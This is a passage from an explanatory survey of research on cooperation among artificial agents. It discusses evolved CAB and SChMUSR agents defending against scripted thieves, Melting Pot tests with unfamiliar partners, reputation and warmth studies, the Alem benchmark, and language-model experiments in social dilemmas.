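| Evolved onward from the hand-set values | No | 9.4 (±0.4) | 144.9 (±2.8) | 37 |
| Evolved onward from the hand-set values | Yes | 19.6 (±4.2) | 125.1 (±7.3) | 41 |

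The researchers trained the agents in the first row the same way as those that traded successfully with people. Two CATs were enough to ruin these agents' popularity. Agents that evolved from random values alongside CATs learned to keep their tokens, which preserved most of their popularity but left them almost none to trade. If all ten players had kept all their tokens throughout, each would have finished with a popularity of 74.

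The hand-set agents, which retaliate against anyone who attacks a friend, show that the CAB program can handle the threat. Several lost a lot of popularity early in a typical game, but they all survived, disarmed the CATs and then grew by trading. On average they finished with far more popularity than the CATs had in any of the five conditions, even when the CATs' theft succeeded.

Kretchmer and Crandall list the hand-coded values from earlier CAB research. On scales from 0 to 100, a CAB agent gives a priority of 100 to avenging a theft from itself, 90 to avenging a friend, and 0 to unprovoked attack. It looks for a group with 70% of the society's total strength and always keeps at least a fifth of its tokens. It also checks who struck first, so it doesn't normally punish a player for justified retaliation.

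### Why evolution abandons the defence of friends

The most informative results are in the last two rows of the table, where Skaggs and colleagues started evolution from settings that already worked and the agents got worse. Without CATs in training, the agents had little use for their defences, so random changes could erode them. But agents trained with CATs also lost the ability to defend themselves. Skaggs and colleagues attribute this to evolution scoring each agent on its own success, which pushed agents away from attacking anyone.

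A calculation shows why that can happen. In the 2024 script, a CAT works out how much it needs to take to bring its victim to zero and keeps any unused tokens, so it may have a defence of its own. Suppose a CAT at 100 keeps half its tokens. Some traders, also at 100, stop trading for a round and spend everything on attacking it:

| Defenders who attack | Each defender ends with | The CAT loses |
|---|---|---|
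| 1 | 96 | 16 |
| 2 | 104 | 48 |
| 3 | 106.7 | 80 |
| 4 | 108 | 112 |

A trader who stays out of the fight and exchanges everything with an equal ends with 106 points. An agent that defends a friend alone therefore ends with 10 points fewer, while everyone else benefits from the weaker thief. With three defenders, attacking is about as good as trading. An agent that happens to develop a preference for defending friends does worse than its neighbours until enough of them develop it too.

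The same threshold can explain why the hand-set behaviour disappeared. Random mutations keep changing the agents' settings, so some agents stop helping. The remaining defenders then attack in groups that are too small, lose popularity and leave fewer descendants.

The CATs make this worse by always robbing the weakest outsider, so an agent can stay safe by being slightly stronger than another outsider. A defender who loses popularity in a failed counterattack is more likely to be robbed next. The 2024 scoring also counted an agent's standing relative to the others, so an agent could gain from a neighbour's losses. These effects follow from the rules, but Skaggs and colleagues didn't measure how much each contributed.

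### Two versions of the thief

Kretchmer and Crandall returned to the problem in 2026. They first tested eCABs, the evolved CAB agents, after training them with CATs. The eCABs finished with 71.8, close to the 71.5 in the earlier study, but the CATs finished with 0.39 instead of 65.3. Kretchmer and Crandall attribute the CATs' collapse to the eCABs' learned defence and don't discuss the older figure.

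The 2024 paper describes a CAT that keeps the tokens it doesn't need, while the 2026 paper describes one that spends everything on the attack in every round after the first. This could account for most of the gap between the two published figures. A CAT that kept everything for thirty rounds would finish with 74, and one whose attacks all failed from the second round would finish with 0.15. The published figures are close to these extremes.

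To produce the older figure, a CAT that gained nothing from theft would have had to keep about 98% of its tokens. It might have kept that many if it couldn't find a victim it could bring to zero. It might also have mistaken the CAB agents for other CATs, because an agent that keeps everything in the first round sends the same signal as a CAT. Both explanations are inferences from the rules, and neither paper tests them.

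The newer figure is also puzzling. In the earlier worked example, two CATs destroy players who only keep tokens, so keeping alone shouldn't have reduced the CATs to 0.39. The eCABs probably fought back a little. The most similar agents in the new study used about 2% of their tokens to steal, close to the 2.5% needed for the six-player counterattack.

The change of script also affects what the test measures. A CAT that spends everything has no defence, so a player at 100 can profit from attacking it alone, ending the round with 112. Some of the success in the 2026 study may therefore come from an opponent that is easier to punish.

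The hCABs, which Skaggs and Crandall fitted to records of human play, did worse than the eCABs against the new CATs. They finished with 56.8 on average and the CATs with 48.0. Only half of the CATs ended below 5, which Kretchmer and Crandall count as "mitigated", compared with 99% in games with eCABs. Often, the CATs attacked the hCABs one at a time until none had any popularity left. The study didn't include people, so it can't show whether experienced human players would organise a better defence.

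### Fear and chat

Kretchmer and Crandall extended CAB to help agents fight back together. The resulting agent, SChMUSR (Strategic Chatbot for Motivating Unified Synergistic Response), adds twelve settings to CAB's thirty. Some govern a measure of threat that the researchers call fear, and the rest govern chat and trust.

A SChMUSR agent's fear of a group $G$ is

$$F_G = \tfrac14\left(\theta_1 F^{\text{agg}}_G + \theta_2 F^{\text{size}}_G + \theta_3 F^{\text{growth}}_G + \theta_4 F^{\text{contagion}}_G\right),$$

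where the weights $\theta$ are settings that evolve. Aggression is the share of a player's influence on others that is harmful, averaged over the group. Size compares the group's total popularity with that of the agent's own group, and growth compares how much each has gained recently. Contagion counts how many other players have said they fear the group.

If fear exceeds a threshold, the agent chooses between attacking, keeping tokens for defence and carrying on as before. It attacks if it expects enough help to succeed.

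The definitions give some clues about why fear alone might not help against CATs. Two CATs with a combined popularity of 200 cause no fear of size in a group of three players with 300. The growth term is also a poor alarm during a robbery. The supplement defines it as

$$F^{\text{growth}}_G = \max\left(0,\; \min\left[1,\; \frac{\Delta P_G}{\Delta P_{\text{own}}} - 1\right]\right),$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in a group's popularity over recent rounds. If the thieves gain 30 while the agent's group loses 50, the fraction is −0.6 and the fear is zero. Unless the code treats this case separately, the agent stops fearing the thieves' growth when its own group starts to shrink. Contagion requires chat, so an agent without chat would have to rely mostly on aggression, and CAB already responds to that through its rules for retaliation.

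Agents chat using five fixed types of message: they can propose a group, announce how they will use their tokens, accuse a player, say whom they fear, and agree or disagree. An agent that has decided to attack calculates how much strength the attack needs and tries to recruit others by announcing its own contribution. This helps a lone defender, who would otherwise have to guess whether anyone else will join.

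An agent's trust in a player also rises if the player gives at least the amount they promised and falls if they give less. It also falls when someone accuses the player, by an amount that depends on how much the agent trusts the accuser. The CAT script contains no messages, so the thieves never tested this system by lying. A thief that could promise help or accuse an innocent player might be much harder to stop.

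### Training among copies

Kretchmer and Crandall also changed who the agents played with as they evolved. In the Random condition, as in 2024, an agent's partners came from the whole evolving pool. In the Homogeneous condition, all its partners other than the CATs were copies with the same settings. In the Mixed condition, half of the agents were copies and the rest came from the pool.

Every training game lasted 30 rounds and included two CATs. Training ran for 200 generations, and in each generation the pool's 100 agents played 100 games each. An agent's score was its average final popularity, with no separate credit for relative standing.

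Four combinations of fear and chat under three kinds of training produced twelve types of agent. Kretchmer and Crandall tested each type in 100 games with eight SChMUSR agents and two CATs. They drew the agents at random from the 25 best settings at the end of evolution, so even those trained with copies now played with agents that weren't necessarily identical to them. The SChMUSR agents' average final popularity was:

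| Mechanisms added | Random partners | Half copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 136.3 | 149.0 |
| Fear | 72.6 | 135.4 | 146.5 |
| Chat | 85.0 | 153.3 | 180.9 |
| Fear and chat | 95.6 | 159.7 | 176.2 |

Training had the largest effect. Chat also had a significant effect, which was greatest among agents trained with copies. Fear alone had no significant effect, but the two mechanisms together helped somewhat in the Random condition.

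The paper doesn't mention repeating the evolutionary runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. In the Random condition, agents with neither mechanism are essentially CAB agents, yet they finished with 81.5 and the eCABs with 71.8. If two such similar agents can differ by 10 points, the apparent 9-point drop from fear in that condition is weak evidence of a real effect. The 67-point gap between random partners and copies is much harder to attribute to chance.

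Almost every type of agent defeated the CATs, not just those trained with copies. With neither mechanism, agents from the Random condition mitigated 95.6% of CATs and those trained with copies mitigated 93.4%. The two groups differed more in how they used their tokens. The Random agents kept 81% and gave away 18%, while those trained with copies kept 44% and gave away 52%. Training with copies mainly produced agents that could trade despite the threat.

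Even these agents usually reacted late. In a typical game, the two CATs badly weakened two SChMUSR agents before the other agents eliminated the CATs. Of the six agents that had escaped serious loss, five then grew richer together and one lost favour with the main group. The average therefore combines agents that prospered with agents that the others did not rescue in time. Chat reduced both problems, since agents with chat defeated slightly more CATs and kept fewer tokens. Among agents trained with copies, chat raised the share of CATs mitigated from 93.4% to 97.1%.

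None of these agents reached the 262 that the hand-set CAB agents achieved in 2024. The two CAT scripts differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that evolution still hasn't found the best available settings.

### Why copies change the incentive

When an agent's partners come from a varied pool, changing its settings affects only its own behaviour. If the change makes it defend friends, it bears the burden while other agents get most of the benefit. When all its partners are copies of it, the change applies to them too, so an agent that defends its friends is also defended by them, and one that hoards tokens plays with other hoarders. Its expected score is then the average score of a society in which every agent uses its settings.

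Biologists know this effect from helping among relatives. Nowak's condition, which has the same form as his conditions for reciprocity, is that helping spreads if $r > c/b$, where $r$ is the relatedness between helper and recipient. If we take $r$ to be the share of copies among an agent's partners, it is 1 when all partners are copies and close to 0 in the Random condition. The threshold $c/b$ in the Junior High Game is again about 0.73, so selection favours even unconditional giving when all partners are copies.

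In the Mixed condition, $r$ is about a half, which is below the threshold, yet those agents did nearly as well. Copies probably also help reciprocity get started. According to the replicator calculation for direct reciprocity, when games average 30 rounds, reciprocators spread once they make up about 9% of the players. A single new reciprocator in a pool of 100 makes up only 1%, but in the Mixed condition it has copies of itself to trade with from its first game.

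This makes it harder to describe the agents as self-interested. They pursue their own popularity during a game, but training with copies selects settings that benefit the whole group. Kretchmer and Crandall compare this training to centralized training with decentralized execution, in which a team learns together and its members then act separately. That method normally assumes a common goal, which a society of copies comes close to having.

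### Playing with different partners

Agents that expect thieves could be too suspicious to do well in a peaceful society. Kretchmer and Crandall therefore tested the SChMUSR agents in two societies without CATs. One had ten SChMUSR agents, and the other had five SChMUSR agents and five hCABs. Agents trained with copies had these final popularities:

| Mechanisms added | Among ten SChMUSR agents | Beside five hCABs | The hCABs |
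|---|---|---|---|
| None | 282.9 | 200.3 | 321.0 |
| Fear | 243.4 | 184.0 | 285.3 |
| Chat | 265.1 | 229.8 | 243.5 |
| Fear and chat | 255.0 | 226.7 | 221.9 |

The first column shows that training with CATs didn't prevent cooperation. The copies reached about half of the 574 that thirty rounds of full mutual giving would produce. Agents from the Random condition with neither mechanism finished with 122.8 and kept 62% of their tokens, although there were no thieves.

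Without fear or chat, the SChMUSR agents finished 121 points behind the hCABs they played with. In many games, both kinds of agent grew steadily. In others, one or more hCABs became powerful and then attacked the rest, eliminating SChMUSR agents and some other hCABs. Kretchmer and Crandall never saw a SChMUSR agent do this, so only the hCABs' average includes gains from these occasional attacks.

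A CAT reveals itself by the second round, while an hCAB can be a good trading partner until it is strong enough to profit from attacking, when its victims may no longer be able to stop it. The researchers designed fear partly to help agents notice a player's growth before that point, but the agents had evolved with CATs and never needed to learn this. Kretchmer and Crandall suggest training with hCABs as a next step.

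Chat nearly closed the gap between the SChMUSR agents and the hCABs. It raised the SChMUSR agents' average popularity by 30 points but lowered the hCABs' by 78, so the society's average fell from 261 to 237. The CAB program behind the hCABs has no chat, which gave the SChMUSR agents a private channel. They may have used it to restrain powerful hCABs or to trade more exclusively among themselves, but average popularity can't show which.

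Training with copies helped somewhat with unfamiliar partners. Without either mechanism, agents trained this way finished with 200 beside hCABs, compared with 114 for agents from the Random condition. But they still had four partners of their own kind in every game. The study has no game in which a single SChMUSR agent joins strangers, or in which SChMUSR agents and hCABs face CATs together.

A lone agent placed among strangers would be in a more difficult position. It would have learned to fight thieves in a society where others were likely to join in, and players who don't use its five types of message wouldn't understand its calls for help. Its willingness to fight would be useful if the strangers defended one another anyway, but otherwise it could end up fighting alone and taking losses to keep everyone else safe.

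## Trained agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games from the AI company DeepMind, tests whether trained agents can handle unfamiliar partners. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they act many times in a game and receive a numerical reward for certain results, such as collecting an apple. After each batch of play, the training program makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that were followed by more reward than expected.

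### How Melting Pot tests agents

In most of the games, players move around a two-dimensional world and see an area of 11 by 11 squares. Researchers can train their agents in that world for as long as they like. For the test, they add background players the agents have never met and count only the trained agents' scores. Because only the co-players are new, a drop in score points to a social weakness.

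*Melting Pot 2.0*, the 2022 version, contains more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Its designers either trained the background players with altered rewards, such as a penalty for attacking anyone, or wrote simple scripts that switch them between trained behaviours.

The usual alternative to testing agents with unfamiliar partners is self-play, in which agents play only with copies of themselves or with agents they trained with. Agents that learn together can adapt so closely to one another's habits that they cooperate poorly with anyone else. Self-play can't reveal this problem because the agents only meet partners whose habits they have already adapted to.

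Commons Harvest, a game about sharing an orchard, shows how large the error can be. A picked apple has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step if at least three other apples are nearby, a 0.1% chance if only one is, and no chance if none are. Players therefore need to leave some apples in every patch, but anyone who does risks losing them to others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* compares three algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that learns from the whole group's average reward. In the tests, as *Melting Pot 2.0* describes them, five trained agents play with one of two pairs of background players, both of which overharvest. Players can "zap" others to remove them from the game for a while, and one of the pairs does so readily.

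| Agents | Score in self-play | With two overharvesters who zap | With two who never zap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.1–16.3 | 16.1–16.2 | 15.9–16.7 |
| Prosocial | 51.2–65.7 | 16.4–24.5 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Random moves | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

In self-play, the prosocial agents do three to four times as well as the selfish ones. Even agents that move randomly beat the selfish agents in self-play, presumably because they pick too slowly to destroy the orchard. But with two peaceful overharvesters in the orchard, the prosocial agents do worse than the selfish ones, probably because the overharvesters eat the apples that the prosocial agents leave.

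Scores with unfamiliar partners can also mislead. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random got the best score because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks. *Melting Pot 2.0* also reports scores on a scale that usually runs from a random agent to an agent trained directly on the test. In the game Coins, every algorithm looks good on this scale because the random agent does so badly, but none learned to cooperate.

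The 2022 results are a historical baseline from standard algorithms that nobody had carefully tuned. *CoDreamer* (2024), which presents a training method for agents that communicate, uses four of the games but leaves out the scenarios with background players. Its agents outperformed a standard algorithm, but that result doesn't show how they would perform with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) is closer to the original purpose, using six games to train agents that adapt to both collaborators and competitors. The Concordia contest applies the same idea to language models.

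### Gift Refinements: when is it worth trusting a stranger?

Gift Refinements is the Melting Pot game most like the Junior High Game, but players find their tokens on the ground instead of receiving them as an allowance. A player can consume a token or give it away. A raw token becomes three refined tokens when given away, and each of those becomes three further refined tokens if the recipient gives it away. After that, tokens can still be given away but no longer multiply. Consuming a token earns one point, however refined it is.

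Suppose Ann finds one raw token and Ben has none:

| What they do | Ann's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Ann consumes the token | 1 | 0 |
| Ann gives it to Ben, who keeps all three | 0 | 3 |
| Ann gives it to Ben, who gives one of the three back | 3 | 2 |
| They refine everything and share the result | 5 | 4 |

Ann gains from giving only if Ben returns something, and in a single exchange Ben gets more by keeping everything. The last row requires more trust. Ben could give all three tokens to Ann, who would then hold nine and could return four. That takes eight gifts, and for part of that time each player depends entirely on the other. They can reduce the risk by alternating smaller gifts.

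Generosity is worth more here than in the Junior High Game. Giving away a raw token loses the giver one point and gains the receiver three, so Nowak's threshold for reciprocity is one third instead of 0.73.

The game has seven test scenarios:

| Background players | Trained agents | What works well |
|---|---|---|
| Givers | One | Find a giver and collect gifts |
| Players who only consume | One | Gather tokens and consume them alone |
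| One giver | Five | Have at least one agent collect its gifts |
| One player who only consumes | Five | Gather alone or trade with one another, but give the newcomer nothing |
| Four players who only consume, and one giver | One | Work out who the giver is and stay close |
| Extreme givers, who consume only fully refined tokens | One | Take their gifts or give them tokens to refine |
| One extreme giver | Five | Trade with it or with one another |

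None of these background players gives only to those who give back. Most of the givers are explicitly described as continuing to give even if the agent returns nothing. The scenarios therefore test whether an agent can recognise a generous partner, but an agent that never repays a gift could still do well. It would probably do badly with people, who can stop giving.

Some scenarios in the Clean Up game include partners that cooperate only if enough others do. In this game, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and players have to leave the orchard to clean it. One background player helps only when at least two others are cleaning, and another only when at least three are, so an agent that free-rides can lose their help. Among the algorithms in *Melting Pot 2.0*, only the prosocial versions did significantly better than random in Clean Up.

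### What identifiability changed in Clean Up

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) used a five-player version of Clean Up to study reputation. The study put 120 people into 24 groups, and each group played seven two-minute games under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and participants saw only their own bar. Players could also fine one another, losing 4 points to take 40 from the target.

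The researchers measured the benefit of free-riding by counting the apples players collected. When all five players did a substantial amount of cleaning, they averaged 372 apples each. A player who left the cleaning to the other four averaged 466. If nobody did much cleaning, the average was only 110, while a player who cleaned alone got 150. Players therefore collected more apples by free-riding when the others cleaned, but more by cleaning when nobody else did. This is a weaker conflict than in the public goods game, where not contributing is always best for the individual.

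The agents didn't discover the value of a good reputation by themselves. The researchers added a second reward to the points from apples:

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c_{\text{self}}, 0) - \beta \max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar{c}, 0).$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. With $\alpha$ around 2.7 and $\beta$ around 0.18, an agent loses about 27 points for being 10 units below the average but only 1.8 for being 10 units above it. In the anonymous condition, agents could see others' cleaning only from within nine squares, which weakened the penalty for staying in the orchard. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five.

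| Average per group and game | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Identifiability raised the score by 25% for people and 78% for agents. Their raw scores aren't comparable because the human games lasted twice as many steps and had different settings. For agents, the increase in cleaning mainly confirms that the added reward worked. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that a reputation mechanism alone wasn't enough to make agents cooperate, but adding an internal reward could be.

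The human result is better evidence that reputation matters, since nobody programmed the participants to care about it. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. But in the identifiable condition, players could both recognise one another and see an exact record of everyone's work, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

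McKee and colleagues used the agents to predict how groups would organise the work, and concluded that identifiable groups take turns at the river. The evidence for this is much stronger for agents than for people. Turn-taking is scored from 0, when one player takes every turn, to 1, when all five players rotate. Five players who entered the river in a random order, each equally likely to go next, would average about 0.59. Identifiable human groups scored 0.62, which is slightly higher than in the anonymous condition. That increase is statistically clear, but the score is still close to the random average. In the researchers' analysis, turn-taking accounts for 71 of the 245 extra points that identifiable human groups earned, compared with 124 of 265 for agents.

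*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that anonymous groups fail and that groups that solve the problem do so by taking turns. The 2021 figures suggest a milder conclusion, since anonymous human groups still earned 80% as much as identifiable ones, and most of the identifiable groups' advantage came from something other than turn-taking.

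Every agent in this experiment also came from the same training population as its partners, so the study doesn't show how well the agents' concern for reputation would work among strangers.

### People judge their partners in Coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), the unfamiliar partners were people. The game was Coins, in which two players of different colours collect coins that each match one player's colour. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. If both players take every coin they can, about half the coins each one takes are the other's colour, so gains and losses cancel out and their combined score stays near zero. If both take only their own colour, every coin taken adds a point to the combined score.

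The researchers trained a selfish agent, which learned to take everything, and a prosocial one, which learned to leave the other player's coins alone. They also made a clumsy version of each by overriding about half of its actions. Altogether, 501 people took part in three studies:

| Study | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Played 12 one-minute games with all four agents, rated each partner and said which they preferred |
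| 2 | 99 | Did the same with two points added to every payoff, so nobody could lose points |
| 3 | 301 | Played one game with one agent, rated it and chose whether to play again with it or alone |

The ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned" formed a measure of warmth, and those for "competent" and "intelligent" a measure of competence. Together, these measures predicted people's preferences better than the number of points they had scored in all three studies. By the researchers' measure, the ratings explained about 24% of the variation in choices in the third study, and the score explained 10%. Each step up in warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose to play with the agent again.

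People rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents, and one wrote that they wanted to erase a selfish agent's code. The ratings are weaker evidence about what causes a preference, because a person who enjoyed a game might both call the partner warm and want to play again.

Unexpectedly, people in the first two studies tended to prefer partners they considered less competent. In the third, competence had no clear effect on people's choice. A clumsy selfish agent takes fewer coins, which may explain why people preferred it to the efficient one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because competence ratings still helped predict preferences after the researchers accounted for score.

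These results show that tests that measure only points are incomplete, because two agents can earn their partner the same number of points and still differ in whether that partner would choose them again.

### Alem: language models against trained agents

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) compares language model agents with trained ones in a survival world called Alem. Three players explore, gather resources, make tools, trade and fight monsters. Some tasks require players to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one player starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. Each player has a speciality, and on the Hard setting, attempts at another player's speciality succeed only 10% of the time.

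The language models had no training in Alem, but they received its rules as text and could send messages and keep notes. Thirteen models, each playing in a team of three copies, averaged about 6% of the maximum reward on every difficulty setting. The best results on Hard were much higher:

| Team on Hard | Coordination tasks | Other tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
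| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| Best trained agents, 100 million steps | 5.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Best trained agents, one billion steps | 17.6% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 18.9% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched agents trained for a billion steps. However, its coordination score comes from only ten games and has a 95% range of 13.5% to 21.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Gemini on the other tasks but much worse on coordination, so skill at the game doesn't guarantee skill at working together. The human team reached its score after 455 of the 10,000 available steps. The comparison doesn't include Anthropic's Claude models, and newer models may do better.

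Communication made the largest difference. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on other tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemini often used messages to propose a shared target, assign jobs and agree on timing.

Alem reveals much less about conflict. Its main score counts each achievement once for the whole team, no matter which player unlocks it. Players receive individual rewards and can hurt one another, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they pass up chances to gain by harming a partner, so a model could do well in Alem and still rob its allies in the Junior High Game.

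The main comparison has the same limitation as self-play, because every model plays with copies of itself. Tessera and colleagues therefore tested six mixed teams on Hard. Each team scored lower on coordination than its three models averaged in teams of copies, with a mean gap of 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six did better on the other tasks. One team, made up of Gemini and two smaller Google models, scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the three swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% in teams of copies.

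## Language models in controlled social dilemmas

A low score in Alem can come from poor navigation or fighting as well as poor cooperation. Small games such as the prisoner's dilemma remove most of those other demands. A language model can play them without further training because the rules fit in a short prompt.

The program running the game sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs and the history so far. It then looks in the model's reply for a move in an agreed format, calculates each player's payoffs and adds the result to the next prompt. Teo, for example, used the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues ran with students. Each prompt explains the rules, and later prompts also list what the player and the others gave and what the player earned. The reply has to end with "ANSWER:" and a number from 0 to 20.

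Models generate text partly at random, so researchers run the same game many times. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. The programs that run the games also need a rule for replies they can't parse. Teo's program counted decisions about fines that it couldn't parse as zero, so his figures for fines are probably too low.

Language models' training data also contains a great deal about famous games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the games' names out of its prompts and gives the moves arbitrary labels. It also lets models state a probability for each move and has the program make the random draw, because language models are bad at randomizing.

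### How much the wording matters

Teo compared three descriptions of the public goods game, all with the same payoffs:

| Wording | Who the players are | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Participants in a decision task | How many tokens to put in the pot |
| Cooperative | Teammates working together | How many tokens to contribute to the group |
| Competitive | Players competing to earn the most for themselves | How many tokens to keep or put in the pot, with the aim of maximizing their own earnings |

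He used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He combined each size with five temperatures, two levels of compression, the three wordings, and versions with and without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). In each of the 360 combinations, 24 groups of four copies of the model played ten rounds.

On average, wording had no clear effect on the first contribution. The standardized effect was 0.012 for cooperative wording and 0.013 for competitive wording, each with a standard error of 0.008. Instruction tuning had an effect about ten times as large, at 0.120.

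The averages obscure a difference between small and large models. Small models gave more under competitive than cooperative wording, while large models gave less. The interaction between competitive wording and model size was −0.041 (95% range −0.055 to −0.027). Teo concludes that only the larger models understood the framing. But the competitive prompt also includes an instruction to maximize one's own earnings, which the neutral prompt lacks. The larger models may have been following that instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a competitive tone from that of a selfish goal. The paper is also a working draft and covers only one family of models.

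Other changes that don't affect the incentives can matter more. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a move already filled in as a default. In two social dilemmas, the wording of the line presenting the default affected how far models followed it more than the choice of model did. Models followed the default less when the line gave them permission to use it and more when the line read like an instruction. A trivial rephrasing could move the same model from rarely to usually following the default.

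*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same number, which is like paying players in cents instead of dollars. This gives a payoff-maximizing player no reason to change moves, but the cooperation rates of the five models tested changed, by amounts that depended on the language of the prompt. The translations may explain part of the difference between languages, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the objective differently from the others.

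A cooperation rate from one prompt is weak evidence about how a model generally behaves. Repeating the prompt a thousand times reduces random error but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different prompt.

Teo's results also show that a model can respond to a game's description without working through its incentives. The largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, as theory would suggest. But when the prompt identified the final round, after which nobody could reward or punish the model, it still gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. People in Teo's comparison data reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, and none of the 360 combinations reproduced that decline.

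### Four games and four ways to change them

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, then tested whether changes to a game's rules would lead selfish players to cooperate. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. A model with reasoning works through a problem at length before it answers.

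Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from \$2 to \$5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus \$2, and the other earns the lower price minus \$2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by a dollar, which drives both prices down to \$2.

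In the trust game, the first player chooses whether to invest another \$4 in the second player's business, which multiplies investments by four. The second player chooses whether to share the returns, without knowing whether the first invested the extra money.

| Game | Everyone cooperates | One player exploits the others | Everyone defects | Continuation chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 3 | 1 each | 50% |
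| Public goods | 1.5 each | 2 | 1 each | 50% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 6 | 2 each | 25% |
| Trust | 10 each | 20 | 4 each | 62.5% |

When players meet just once, the only equilibrium in each game is for everyone to defect. Tewolde and colleagues tested four changes that make cooperation an equilibrium as well.

**Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability $w$ after each round. Suppose everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever. If $R$ is the payoff when everyone cooperates, $T$ the payoff from exploiting the others and $P$ the payoff when everyone defects, cooperating is better if

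$$\frac{R}{1-w} > T + \frac{wP}{1-w}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w > \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

This formula gives the last column of the table. The experiment used a continuation chance of 80%, which is high enough in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who always cooperates can expect 10 points, while one who defects at the start can expect 7. The models saw only the three most recent rounds, but Tewolde and colleagues prove that three rounds are also enough.

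**Reputation.** Players get a new partner every round and see a record of that partner's recent games. Cooperation is an equilibrium if players cooperate with partners in good standing, defect against the rest, and lose their own good standing only by defecting against someone who still has it. To apply this rule, players need to know how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, since a past defection may have been a justified punishment. The researchers therefore tested a short record, which covers only the partner's own games, and a full record, which also covers the earlier games of the partner's previous partners.

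**Mediation.** Players can delegate their move to a mediator, which follows a plan that everyone has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan can be for the mediator to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

In a contract, players agree to pay one another depending on what they do. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Each player then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

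The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves. Each model proposed one, all the players voted, and they played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. None of the four changes forces anyone to cooperate, and universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of them.

### What the six models did

In the single-shot games, the five newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

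In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The average is the paper's own figure. The scores for each game are converted here from the paper's raw payoffs, using the same scale.

| Change to the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
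| Reputation, full record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two scores were within 0.05 of each other.

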